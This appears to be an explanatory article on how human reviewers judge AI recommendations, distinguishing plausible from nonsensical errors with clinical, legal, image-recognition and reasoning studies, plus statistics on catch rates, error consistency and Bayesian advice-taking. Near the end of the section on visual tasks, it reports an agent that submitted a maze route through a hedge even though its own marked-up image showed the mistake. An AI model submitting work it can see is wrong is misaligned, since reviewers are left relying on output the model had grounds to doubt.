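# Plausible and nonsensical AI errors: how reviewers decide whether to trust a machine's recommendation

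## What makes an AI error plausible or nonsensical?

Many AI systems give advice that a person has to approve before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan that software has already marked, or a lawyer checks a draft that a chatbot wrote. These people are reviewers, who decide whether to accept, change or reject a machine's recommendation. A wrong recommendation is a plausible error if it looks reasonable to the reviewer on the information at hand, and a nonsensical error if the reviewer can see that it makes no sense in the case. Reviewers use the difference to decide what to do with a single recommendation and how far to trust the system afterwards.

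One clinical system in Kenya produced errors of both kinds. In early 2024, Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, added a button called AI Consult to its electronic patient records. The button sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returned comments on diagnosis and treatment. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. In one, the notes contained the abbreviation FGC, for "fair general condition", a routine remark that the patient looks reasonably well. The system expanded it as female genital circumcision. Public health writers do use FGC for female genital cutting, which explains the error, but that meaning makes no sense as a remark on how a patient looks. The clinician reading the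 output had written the abbreviation and would have known what it meant.

The other error, recommending inappropriate medicine, was less striking. The panel found it in 54 consultations, and in one case a clinician followed harmful advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. A poorly chosen antibiotic looks much like a well-chosen one on the screen, since both are real drugs that clinics prescribe every day. To see the error, the clinician has to know something about the illness that the recommendation doesn't show.

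### Three properties of an error

An error raises three separate questions: whether it looks reasonable to the reviewer, whether a competent person could have made it, and how much damage it does if nobody corrects it. We confuse these questions if we treat the FGC slip as a machine's kind of mistake and the antibiotic as a doctor's, and assume that the strange one is harmless because somebody will spot it.

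Whether an error seems plausible depends on what the reviewer knows. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff who used the same Kenyan system, and one clinician complained that it might classify Zefcolin, a local brand of cough syrup, as an antibiotic. Someone who prescribes Zefcolin every week would see the mistake immediately, while a doctor in Oslo who has never heard of it would have no reason to object. The physicians' panel noted a similar case, in which the system flagged a blood oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal although Nairobi lies at about 1,800 metres, where lower readings are normal.

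A reviewer's existing beliefs also affect whether an error seems plausible. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the recommendations that the panel had classed as major safety concerns and found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered in the notes. Such advice is unlikely to seem strange to the clinician because it agrees with their own decision.

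A human-like error is one that a competent person might have made on the same case. The bad prescriptions in Kenya were human-like, at least in kind, because inappropriate medication was also the most common safety concern in the notes clinicians wrote before consulting the AI. People confuse human-like errors with plausible ones because human-like errors usually look plausible too. Invented legal citations, however, look plausible but are not a mistake a competent lawyer would make.

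In the American case *Mata v Avianca*, a lawyer filed a submission that ChatGPT had drafted. The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English judgment on lawyers who put false citations before the courts, quotes the barristers' regulator, which said the draft credited "nonsensical opinions" to real judges and used docket numbers from unrelated cases. In the English litigation, a barrister's written grounds relied on a homelessness case, *El Gendi v Camden*, citing a year, court and case number. No such case exists, and the number belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. AI may not have been the cause, as the judge who first dealt with the matter was unable to make a finding on that point, according to the New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025).

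A fabricated citation can be plausible without resembling an honest human mistake. Green (2025), a legal commentator, thought it would take "a skilled human forger" to invent names, citations and points of law as plausible as those in the *Ayinde* papers. Careful lawyers sometimes get a year wrong or overstate what a court decided, but they do not accidentally make up a case with parties, a court and a line of reasoning. The High Court mentioned one earlier fake authority that involved no AI, and the barrister who had deliberately arranged it went to prison for twelve months.

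A fabricated case citation looks plausible at a glance because its format is right, but anyone who looks up the case can discover the error. Many lawyers do not check. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025. By 10 October 2026 the count was 2,184, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill. Neither figure includes fabrications that nobody has noticed.

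An error can also be human-like but easy for a reviewer to dismiss. A doctor who trained at sea level might well worry about an oxygen reading of 95% on the first day of a job in Nairobi, but a local colleague would immediately dismiss the concern.

The harm an error can do is also separate from how plausible it looks. The panel in Kenya answered separate questions about hallucination, meaning fabricated or clinically inaccurate content, and harm. It found hallucinations in 50 consultations and potentially harmful recommendations in 115, so more than half of the potentially harmful recommendations must have contained no hallucination. An absurd reading of an abbreviation may waste a few seconds of the clinician's time, or it may put a false surgical history into a patient's record if someone in a hurry lets it through. Plausible errors vary just as widely in the harm they can do. The panel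 rated 78 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations as minor concerns, and follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm from any of them.

### What experiments vary

Researchers who compare plausible errors with nonsensical ones have to construct both kinds, and the ways they have done so are not equivalent. For example, a system might predict how many days a patient will spend in hospital.

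An experimenter can vary the difficulty of the task on which the system fails. Suppose the system predicts a four-day hospital stay for a routine cataract operation, after which nearly everyone goes home the same day. This is an easy-task error because most people would have got it right, even though four days is not an outlandish number in itself. An experimenter can also vary error overlap, the extent to which a machine and a person go wrong on the same cases. Overlap depends on whether the doctor would also have misjudged this patient, which a single answer from the system doesn't show.

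Other experiments vary how close the wrong answer is to a useful one, or how extreme it is compared with what the reviewer expected. These two measures give different results when the correct answer is itself unusual. If a patient ends up staying 90 days, a prediction of 80 is close enough to plan by but seems extreme on the day of admission, while a prediction of 10 seems sensible but is too low to plan by.

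So a result about one kind of absurd error does not automatically apply to another. People who abandon a system after it fails an easy case are probably judging its competence, while people who ignore an extreme number may just be comparing it with their own guess. When two studies of absurd errors seem to conflict, it makes sense to check first what made the errors absurd in each.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

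The studies also differ in what they measure in the reviewer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who receive AI advice, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation. A clinician with no colleague to ask may distrust a system and rely on it anyway. Someone else may trust a system highly because it keeps agreeing with them, though that isn't evidence that it is right.

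Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right on the kind of case at hand. A clinician in Nairobi could be justified in trusting a system on childhood coughs and distrusting it on local drug names, and the system's overall accuracy would be a poor guide to both.

Reviewers over-rely on a machine when they accept its wrong recommendations and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the machine, but the agreement rate alone can't show whether either happened. If a system is right 90 times in 100 and a reviewer agrees with it 90 times in 100, the reviewer may have rejected all ten wrong answers, or may have rejected ten right answers and accepted all the wrong ones.

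### Two numbers for a reviewer

Telling these reviewers apart requires two figures. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject or correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound recommendations that they reject. A reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% on both, one who accepts everything scores zero on both, and one who tosses a coin scores 50% on both, though none of them can tell which recommendations are sound.

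Even so, researchers often pay more attention to over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments, 13 measured it and only eight measured under-reliance by name. The law may add to this imbalance. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on machine output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may therefore have an incentive to build systems that encourage overseers to overcorrect, which could bias them against AI output in general. Overseers with that bias would still catch a high share of the AI's errors.

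In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on topics such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the likelihood that an offender would be rearrested. When a person's own answer differed from the machine's, people rejected wrong advice 80% of the time (the catch rate) and correct advice 66% of the time (the false rejection rate). Out of every 100 cases, the machine disagreed with the person and was right in about 21 and wrong in about 13. People therefore rejected about 14 correct recommendations and about ten wrong ones.

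Those rates cover only cases where the person and the machine openly disagreed. The machine was wrong in about 23 cases out of 100, so in about ten of those the person had already made the same mistake. If people keep an answer that the machine confirms, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, all ten errors go uncorrected. The catch rate then falls to about 45% of all the machine's errors, and the false rejection rate falls to about 18% of all its correct recommendations.

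### Telling right from wrong, and leaning

A reviewer can catch a large share of an AI's errors by being good at spotting them or by being suspicious of its recommendations in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, distinguishes between the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

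Recommendations vary in how suspicious they look to a reviewer. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects any recommendation that looks more suspicious than that. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two groups, and it measures how well the reviewer can tell right advice from wrong. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold, and it measures the reviewer's general tendency to accept or reject. Moving the threshold raises or lowers the rejection rates for right and wrong recommendations together. The reviewer can catch more errors while rejecting less good advice only if the groups are further apart.

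If H is the share of correct advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The pooled disagreement figures, H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. A d′ of zero would be guesswork, so people had some discernment but not much. A positive c means a lean towards rejection.

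If the same people had a neutral lean and unchanged discernment, their catch rate would drop from 80% to about 59%, and their false rejection rate would drop from 66% to about 41%. Even with the lower catch rate, they would make fewer mistakes in these disagreements, about 14 per 100 cases instead of 16 or 17, because the machine was right more often than not.

The line between plausible and nonsensical errors can also shift unnoticed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of an AI aid can change how much evidence people demand without the change showing up in measures such as accuracy. It also reports that expertise in the subject does not protect people from this effect.

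On this picture, plausible errors are wrong recommendations that fall among the sound ones, and nonsensical errors fall so far away that almost any cutoff for accepting advice would exclude them. A reviewer's d′, the measure of how well they tell sound recommendations from wrong ones, therefore varies with the kind of errors the system makes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat error detection as depending on both how detectable the errors are and how skilled the overseer is. The same clinician would therefore score well against a system that mostly garbles abbreviations and badly against one that mostly picks the wrong antibiotic. The cutoff can also move. A clinician who has just read "female genital circumcision" in a note about a patient's general condition may start rejecting more recommendations, including good ones.

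## Do AI systems make mistakes that people would not make?

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue that they do in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). They wrote that AI errors stand out more for their weirdness than for their frequency or severity. People mostly make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, especially when tired, and will often admit to not knowing much calculus. Schneier and Sanders hold that a language model's errors are spread evenly across subjects, so the model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. It would also sound just as confident when wrong as when right.

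This matters because we design safeguards around the mistakes we expect. Hospital staff count instruments during surgery because they know people sometimes leave one inside the patient.

Schneier and Sanders also noted that some machine errors resemble human ones. Models change their answers when someone rewords a question, as poll respondents do, and they sometimes miss information in the middle of a long document. Schneier and Sanders argued from examples, but other researchers have measured how often people and machines make mistakes on the same cases.

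### Measuring error overlap

Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on most cases even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, simply because both are usually right. A measure of error overlap has to subtract this chance agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) did so by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters. The result is called error consistency:

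κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The person and the machine agree on a case when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means they always succeed and fail together, and a kappa of 0 means one's errors don't help predict the other's.

Suppose a radiologist is right on 85% of scans and a piece of software on 90%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of scans and both wrong on 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%, so the expected agreement is 78%. If they actually agree on 82%, then

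κ = (0.82 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.18.

In 1,000 scans, the software and the radiologist would both be wrong on 35, compared with 15 if their errors were independent. The software would also be wrong on 65 scans that the radiologist read correctly.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two classifiers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. Kappa is harder to interpret when their accuracies differ. In the example above, if the radiologist also misread every scan the software got wrong, they would agree on 95% of scans, but kappa would reach only 0.77. If the software made no errors, kappa would be zero. A low kappa can therefore partly reflect a machine that is more accurate than the person.

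Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong answers the observers gave. If one observer calls a cat a dog and another calls it a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

### Errors in recognising images

Most measurements of error consistency come from image recognition. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people with image models on distorted pictures and found kappas between 0.15 and 0.45. Whether that is low depends on how well people agree with each other. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on pictures with distortions such as blur, noise and reduced contrast. People shared more errors with each other than with almost any of the models. The models that came closest had learned from images and text together.

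The overlap was still well above zero. Some mildly distorted pictures suggested a particular wrong answer, which sometimes fooled both people and models. Klein and colleagues reanalysed similar older data and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that many of the reported differences between models could be noise.

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine that learns from people's labels also picks up their mistakes. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The researchers trained thirteen image classifiers on 40,000 photographs, using three sets of labels from online workers, and then compared the classifiers with the workers on another 10,000. The workers were right about 82% to 83% of the time and the classifiers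 84.5% to 90%.

The researchers then took a set of cases, half with correct answers and half with incorrect ones, and calculated how often two labellers were right or wrong together. Unrelated labellers would score 50%. Pairs of one machine and one person scored between 46% and 49%, while pairs of machines scored at least 59% and in some cases close to 100%, even when the machines had learned from different workers' labels. So the machines made the same mistakes as each other and largely did not repeat those of the people whose labels they had learned from.

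The classifiers attached a confidence score to each answer, and a low score was a good warning that the machine would be wrong. Machine accuracy rose in step with the scores (a slope of 1.00), but human accuracy on the same pictures hardly changed (a slope of 0.11), so the scores were a poor guide to which pictures people would get wrong.

However, Liu, Wei and colleagues also found that the pictures people took longest to label, or disagreed about most, were harder for the machines too. This seems to conflict with the matching scores, probably because each worker's labels contain careless slips. These slips average out in the difficulty measures, which draw on at least 47 people per picture. If so, machine errors differ less from a careful person's than the study suggests. The study also covers only one set of photographs, and its classifiers are much simpler than current AI systems.

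### Wrong answers from language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including their misconceptions, so they might make some of the same mistakes. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested this on 3,202 multiple-choice questions with records of how many students had picked each option. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong answer about 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, chose it about 51% of the time.

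People and models also make similar mistakes about everyday situations. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with a blank to fill from two options. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone can say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder, but both people and models often got this wrong. A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't fully explain the errors.

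The model that best matched the human pattern, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time but matched people less closely. Their remaining errors aren't necessarily strange, because being right where people are wrong also makes a model match them less.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine errors on a set of puzzles called ARC. Each example in a puzzle shows a coloured grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The answers came from more than 1,700 people and two openly available reasoning models, one of them run at three levels of effort. For each wrong answer, the researchers searched for a small alteration to the correct rule that would produce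 exactly that answer. They found one for about half of the human errors and for 52% to 63% of the machine errors.

In one puzzle, the rule was to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most common error was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Like people, the machines produced rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples, and the most common error for both was to base the rule on the wrong feature.

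The researchers also trained statistical classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. The classifiers did fairly well with the weaker model settings, scoring 0.68 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With the two strongest settings, which were more accurate than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than chance. But this comparison leaves out every error that the method could not reproduce as an altered rule, and those may include the strangest errors made by both people and machines.

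Even so, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across puzzles, human and model success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. A strong model may therefore give the same kind of wrong answer a person would, but on a puzzle that most people solve.

Models also avoid some mistakes that people make. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) ran classic experiments on cognitive bias with models that stood in for particular human participants. When guessing repeatedly between a likely and an unlikely outcome, the best strategy is to choose the likely one every time, but many people spread their guesses in proportion to the odds. Every model chose the better strategy, while only 30% of people did. In a test of the sunk cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because one has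 already paid for it, all but one of the models showed the reverse effect.

### Knowing a rule and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models misunderstand concepts in ways people do not. According to the paper, exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. The paper's term "potemkin understanding" refers to Potemkin villages, which were only façades. A model has it if it correctly answers the questions that would prove understanding in a person but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

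For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly stated that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of it. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, compared with the half that guessing would get wrong.

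The argument depends on people being able to use any concept they can define, which is not always the case. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier research in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. The rhyming example still seems odder, since few people would write a line, see that it doesn't rhyme and leave it. Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the failure rates describe an earlier generation.

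### The jagged frontier

People often describe AI ability as jagged, a term that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It means a system performs very well on some inputs and fails on others that look much the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

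Reviewers can sometimes predict where an AI system will fail by asking which cases they would find hard themselves, but how well this works depends on the subject. In competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) found a moderate correlation, about −0.52, between how hard people rated a problem and how often models solved it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models on most of the datasets it examined. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, some measures of human difficulty correlated negatively with difficulty for models.

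People and AI models can find different things difficult when marking schoolwork. Human markers may disagree about an answer because the marking scheme is vague, while a model may struggle with a child's spelling that a teacher reads easily. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated marking, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well language models marked it.

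Models are not very good at predicting what people will find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well they could estimate the difficulty of exam questions for students. The models tended to underestimate the difficulty, and larger models were not consistently better.

Jagged errors may look random to a user without being random. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* trained small neural networks on an artificial task whose answers depended on five intermediate sums. The networks learned the parts of those sums that the task needed and lost much of the rest, which explained some of their failures. Usually nobody knows the equivalent intermediate steps in a deployed system, so the same sort of failure would seem random.

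A model can also repeat its errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked current models to report the objects in an image several times and found that each tended to miss the same objects and invent the same ones. A different model made only some of the same errors.

Researchers have tried to measure what share of a model's error is inconsistent, but the result depends on the method. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposed a score that runs from 0, if a model always makes the same mistake, to 1, if every error departs from its average behaviour. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that the score is close to 1 on any question where the model's most common answer is correct, even if it rarely gives another answer, so a model that is right 99 times out of 100 would look almost completely inconsistent on that question.

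Results on long tasks give Schneier and Sanders more support. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that AI results on coding tasks fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that each further stretch of work carries the same risk of failure. One way to check this is to divide the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time. A constant hazard rate gives a ratio of 0.32. Models since GPT-4 have a ratio of about 0.2, which is closer to the constant rate than to the human ratio of about 0.04. People's lower ratio means that their success rate drops quickly at first and then levels off, so they do better on very long tasks than their results on shorter ones would suggest.

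### Which errors have faded

AI systems have mostly stopped making their most famous absurd errors. In 2024, chatbots were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", and Schneier and Sanders mention others that recommended eating rocks or putting glue on pizza.

In a later example, someone asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, though the car has to be there to be washed. The company Opper AI put a similar question to 53 models, and *BrainBench* (2026) reports that most made the same mistake. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to salience bias, in which the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car. The advice came with sensible reasons about short drives being inefficient, so a reviewer who skimmed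 it might have accepted it.

More capable AI systems tend to make errors that are less obvious. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, on realistic office work. When asked to find customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tiers, a weaker model searched for a customer whose ID was "gold". Stronger models rarely failed at such basic steps and mostly erred by misjudging what the context called for, which is harder to see in the result.

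Descriptions of pictures have improved even more. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them film scenes with complicated social behaviour. The 2017 model described a picture of a boy getting an injection as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." The recent models' descriptions were about as good as the best human ones, and rarely missed, misidentified or invented objects. The main remaining difference was that the models sometimes relied on different parts of the image than people did, which affected the quality of the description less than the other kinds of error did.

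On other visual tasks, models still make errors that hardly any person would make. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models current in July 2026 on 85 problems that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting separate fields in an aerial photograph or following a tangled rope. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Giving the models more reasoning time hardly helped.

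The models undercounted, and they missed a larger share in more crowded scenes. When tracing a path, they usually lost it within the first step or two, and when comparing two similar panels, they tended to answer that nothing had changed. Claude Fable 5 did much better, at 50.6%, when it could write and run its own image-analysis code, but such agents often failed to notice when their code went wrong. One agent's code misidentified a shadow in a maze as a path, which produced a route through a hedge. The agent submitted the route even though its own marked-up image showed the mistake.

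A reviewer who looked at that image would have rejected the route at once. Most of the models' other wrong answers would be harder to spot. If a model reports 11 fields in a photograph that shows 14, the number looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't count the fields.

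## How do reviewers judge a recommendation they cannot check?

When reviewers cannot compare a recommendation with the right answer, they compare it with what they already believe and take a poor fit as a sign of error. A reviewer who has no time to count the fields in an aerial photograph can still judge whether a count of 11 seems about right. A lot of expert review works this way. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory results come back, and a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

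People compare a claim with what they already believe even when they know almost nothing about its source. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate the reliability of someone described in a few words, such as Michael, a clinical nurse specialist. The participants then read a claim from that person and rated the person again. For example, some were told that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink, and others that it is valium. On a scale from 0 to 10, expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1. In a repeat with 79 online workers, expected claims raised the ratings by about as much as before, but unexpected ones lowered them by only 0.2, too little to distinguish from no change.

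### A worked case

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows when this habit makes sense. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has disease A with a probability of 70%, B with 25% and C with 5%. An AI adviser is right 80% of the time, whichever disease the patient has, and its errors fall equally on the other two. If the adviser names C, the chance that it is right is

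P(C | adviser names C) = P(C) × P(adviser names C | C) / P(adviser names C),

where the upright bar means "given that".

Of 1,000 patients like this one, about 700 have A, 250 have B and 50 have C. The adviser names C for 40 of the 50 patients who have it, but also for 70 of those with A and 25 of those with B. It therefore names C 135 times and is right 40 times, or 30% of the time. It is right 73% of the time when it names B (200 out of 275) and 95% of the time when it names A (560 out of 590).

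The adviser recognises C as well as it recognises A, but its diagnosis of C is less trustworthy because C is rare, so most patients who get that diagnosis have something else. The doctor should follow the adviser if it diagnoses B, but stay with A if it diagnoses C, because 70 of the 135 patients it diagnoses with C have A.

These figures depend on how the adviser's errors are spread. Suppose doctors who misdiagnose A usually mistake it for B, and the adviser now does the same in 90% of its errors on patients with A. It still makes 140 errors on those patients, but it mistakes A for B in 126 of them and for C in only 14.

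| Adviser names | Doctor's own probability | Advice is right if errors fall equally | Advice is right if A is usually mistaken for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| B | 25% | 73% | 60% |
| C | 5% | 30% | 51% |

The adviser is still right 80% of the time, but when it names C, C is now the most likely diagnosis. A doctor who keeps rejecting that advice because it looks odd will be wrong slightly more often than right.

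The change also affects how many errors the doctor catches. If the doctor accepts A and B and rejects C, the false rejection rate is 5% in both versions (40 of the 800 sound recommendations), but the catch rate falls from about 48% (95 of the 200 errors) to about 20% (39 of 200). Plausibility is a weaker guide when the machine errs as people do, because more of its errors are answers the doctor half expected.

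### Whether the source knows

Philosophers have studied the same problem in connection with testimony, where a listener has to decide how far to believe a witness of unknown quality. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compared two Bayesian models of it. The simpler one, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, assumes that a source either always reports the truth or reports at random. Let h be the listener's initial probability for the claim, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that a source reporting at random would make this claim anyway. After the listener hears the claim, the probability that the source is reliable becomes

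hr / (hr + (1 − r)a).

If r is 60% and a is 50%, a source's credibility rises from 60% to 68% when it makes a claim the listener thought 70% likely, but falls to 13% when it makes a claim the listener thought 5% likely. The listener still gives the unlikely claim some weight, raising its probability from 5% to about 17%.

The value of a makes a large difference. If a source reporting at random would make the unlikely claim only once in 50 times, hearing the claim raises the probability that the source is reliable from 60% to 79%. An ignorant source would rarely make such a claim, so the source probably knows something. For the same reason, the advice to diagnose C became more credible once the adviser's errors mostly named B. A strange recommendation is good evidence of a mistake only if the system's mistakes tend to be strange in the same way.

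The philosopher Erik Olsson's model also allows for a source that is wrong more often than chance, whose claims are a reason to believe the opposite. Collins and colleagues found that people sometimes reason this way. Participants believed a claim less when they learned it came from an unreliable source, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, than when they had read it with no source. A reviewer who strongly distrusts a system might similarly become surer of their own answer because the system recommended a different one.

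### Advice that is far from one's own estimate

When the recommendation is a number, the fit is a matter of degree. Psychologists measure how far people move towards a recommendation with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, hears 1830 from an adviser and settles on 1890. They have moved 15 years out of a possible 75, so the weight is 0.2. (The canal opened in 1869.)

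*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) used questions like this one to study how students in Israel responded to other students' estimates. The students earned a bonus for accurate answers. In the first experiment, they gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, although the advisers were slightly more accurate than they were. The best average weight would have been 0.44. Yaniv attributes this to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

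In the second experiment, Yaniv varied the distance between the advice and the student's own answer. The gap averaged about 24 years for near advice, 50 for intermediate and 94 for far. The better-informed half of the students gave advice less weight as the gap grew, with weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The less-informed half showed no clear decline, with weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49.

This difference makes sense if people have some idea of how much they know. Someone whose dates are rarely off by more than 40 years can reasonably conclude that an adviser whose date is 90 years from their own has made a mistake, while someone who is guessing has no basis for that conclusion. *Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is* shows formally that a rational person will discount distant advice if they know their own competence better than the adviser's.

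However, people also discount distant advice when it doesn't deserve it. In a third experiment, Yaniv created the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's answer or subtracting the same number from it, so that half of the advice at every distance pointed towards the truth and half pointed away. The better-informed students still gave less weight to far advice (0.23) than to near advice (0.31), and this time the less-informed students did too (0.30 against 0.38). They discounted far advice even when it pointed towards the truth, but the better-informed students gave it more weight (0.27) than far advice that pointed away (0.18), so they evidently knew a little more than their first answers showed.

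Yaniv's advisers were other students, but people also favour their own view over a machine's. In an earlier forecasting experiment that Yaniv cites, people gave their own forecast about twice the weight of a statistical one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each one-point rise in people's confidence in their first answer cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Keeping a confident answer would be sensible if confident people were usually right, but participants were right only about 50% of the time with the AI's help, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

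### When the reviewer is wrong

The main weakness of judging advice by its fit is that the reviewer's errors carry over into the judgement. Suppose disease C has started to spread in the doctor's area without the doctor knowing. Out of 1,000 patients who look like the one above, 400 now have A, 250 have B and 350 have C. If the adviser's errors are split equally between the other two diseases, it is right 81% of the time when it names C, but the doctor still thinks the figure is 30%. If the doctor rejected C every time, they would discard 280 correct diagnoses to avoid 65 wrong ones.

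When the adviser agrees with the doctor, the mistake is harder to notice. Advice that names A is now right 84% of the time, but the doctor believes it is right 95% of the time and has no reason to look further. Guidance from Health Education England, a body responsible for training health service staff, warns clinicians about the risks of accepting AI output uncritically when it matches their intuition and of rejecting it without proper consideration when it doesn't.

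Agreement is also weaker evidence if the doctor and the machine tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the doctor is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%. If their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong on 6% of cases and agree on 62%, and about 90% of their shared answers are right. If they are instead both wrong on 15% of cases, they agree on 80%, but only 81% of their shared answers are right. The doctor would see more agreement and would probably find that reassuring, even though the shared answers are right less often.

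### Confirmation in expert work

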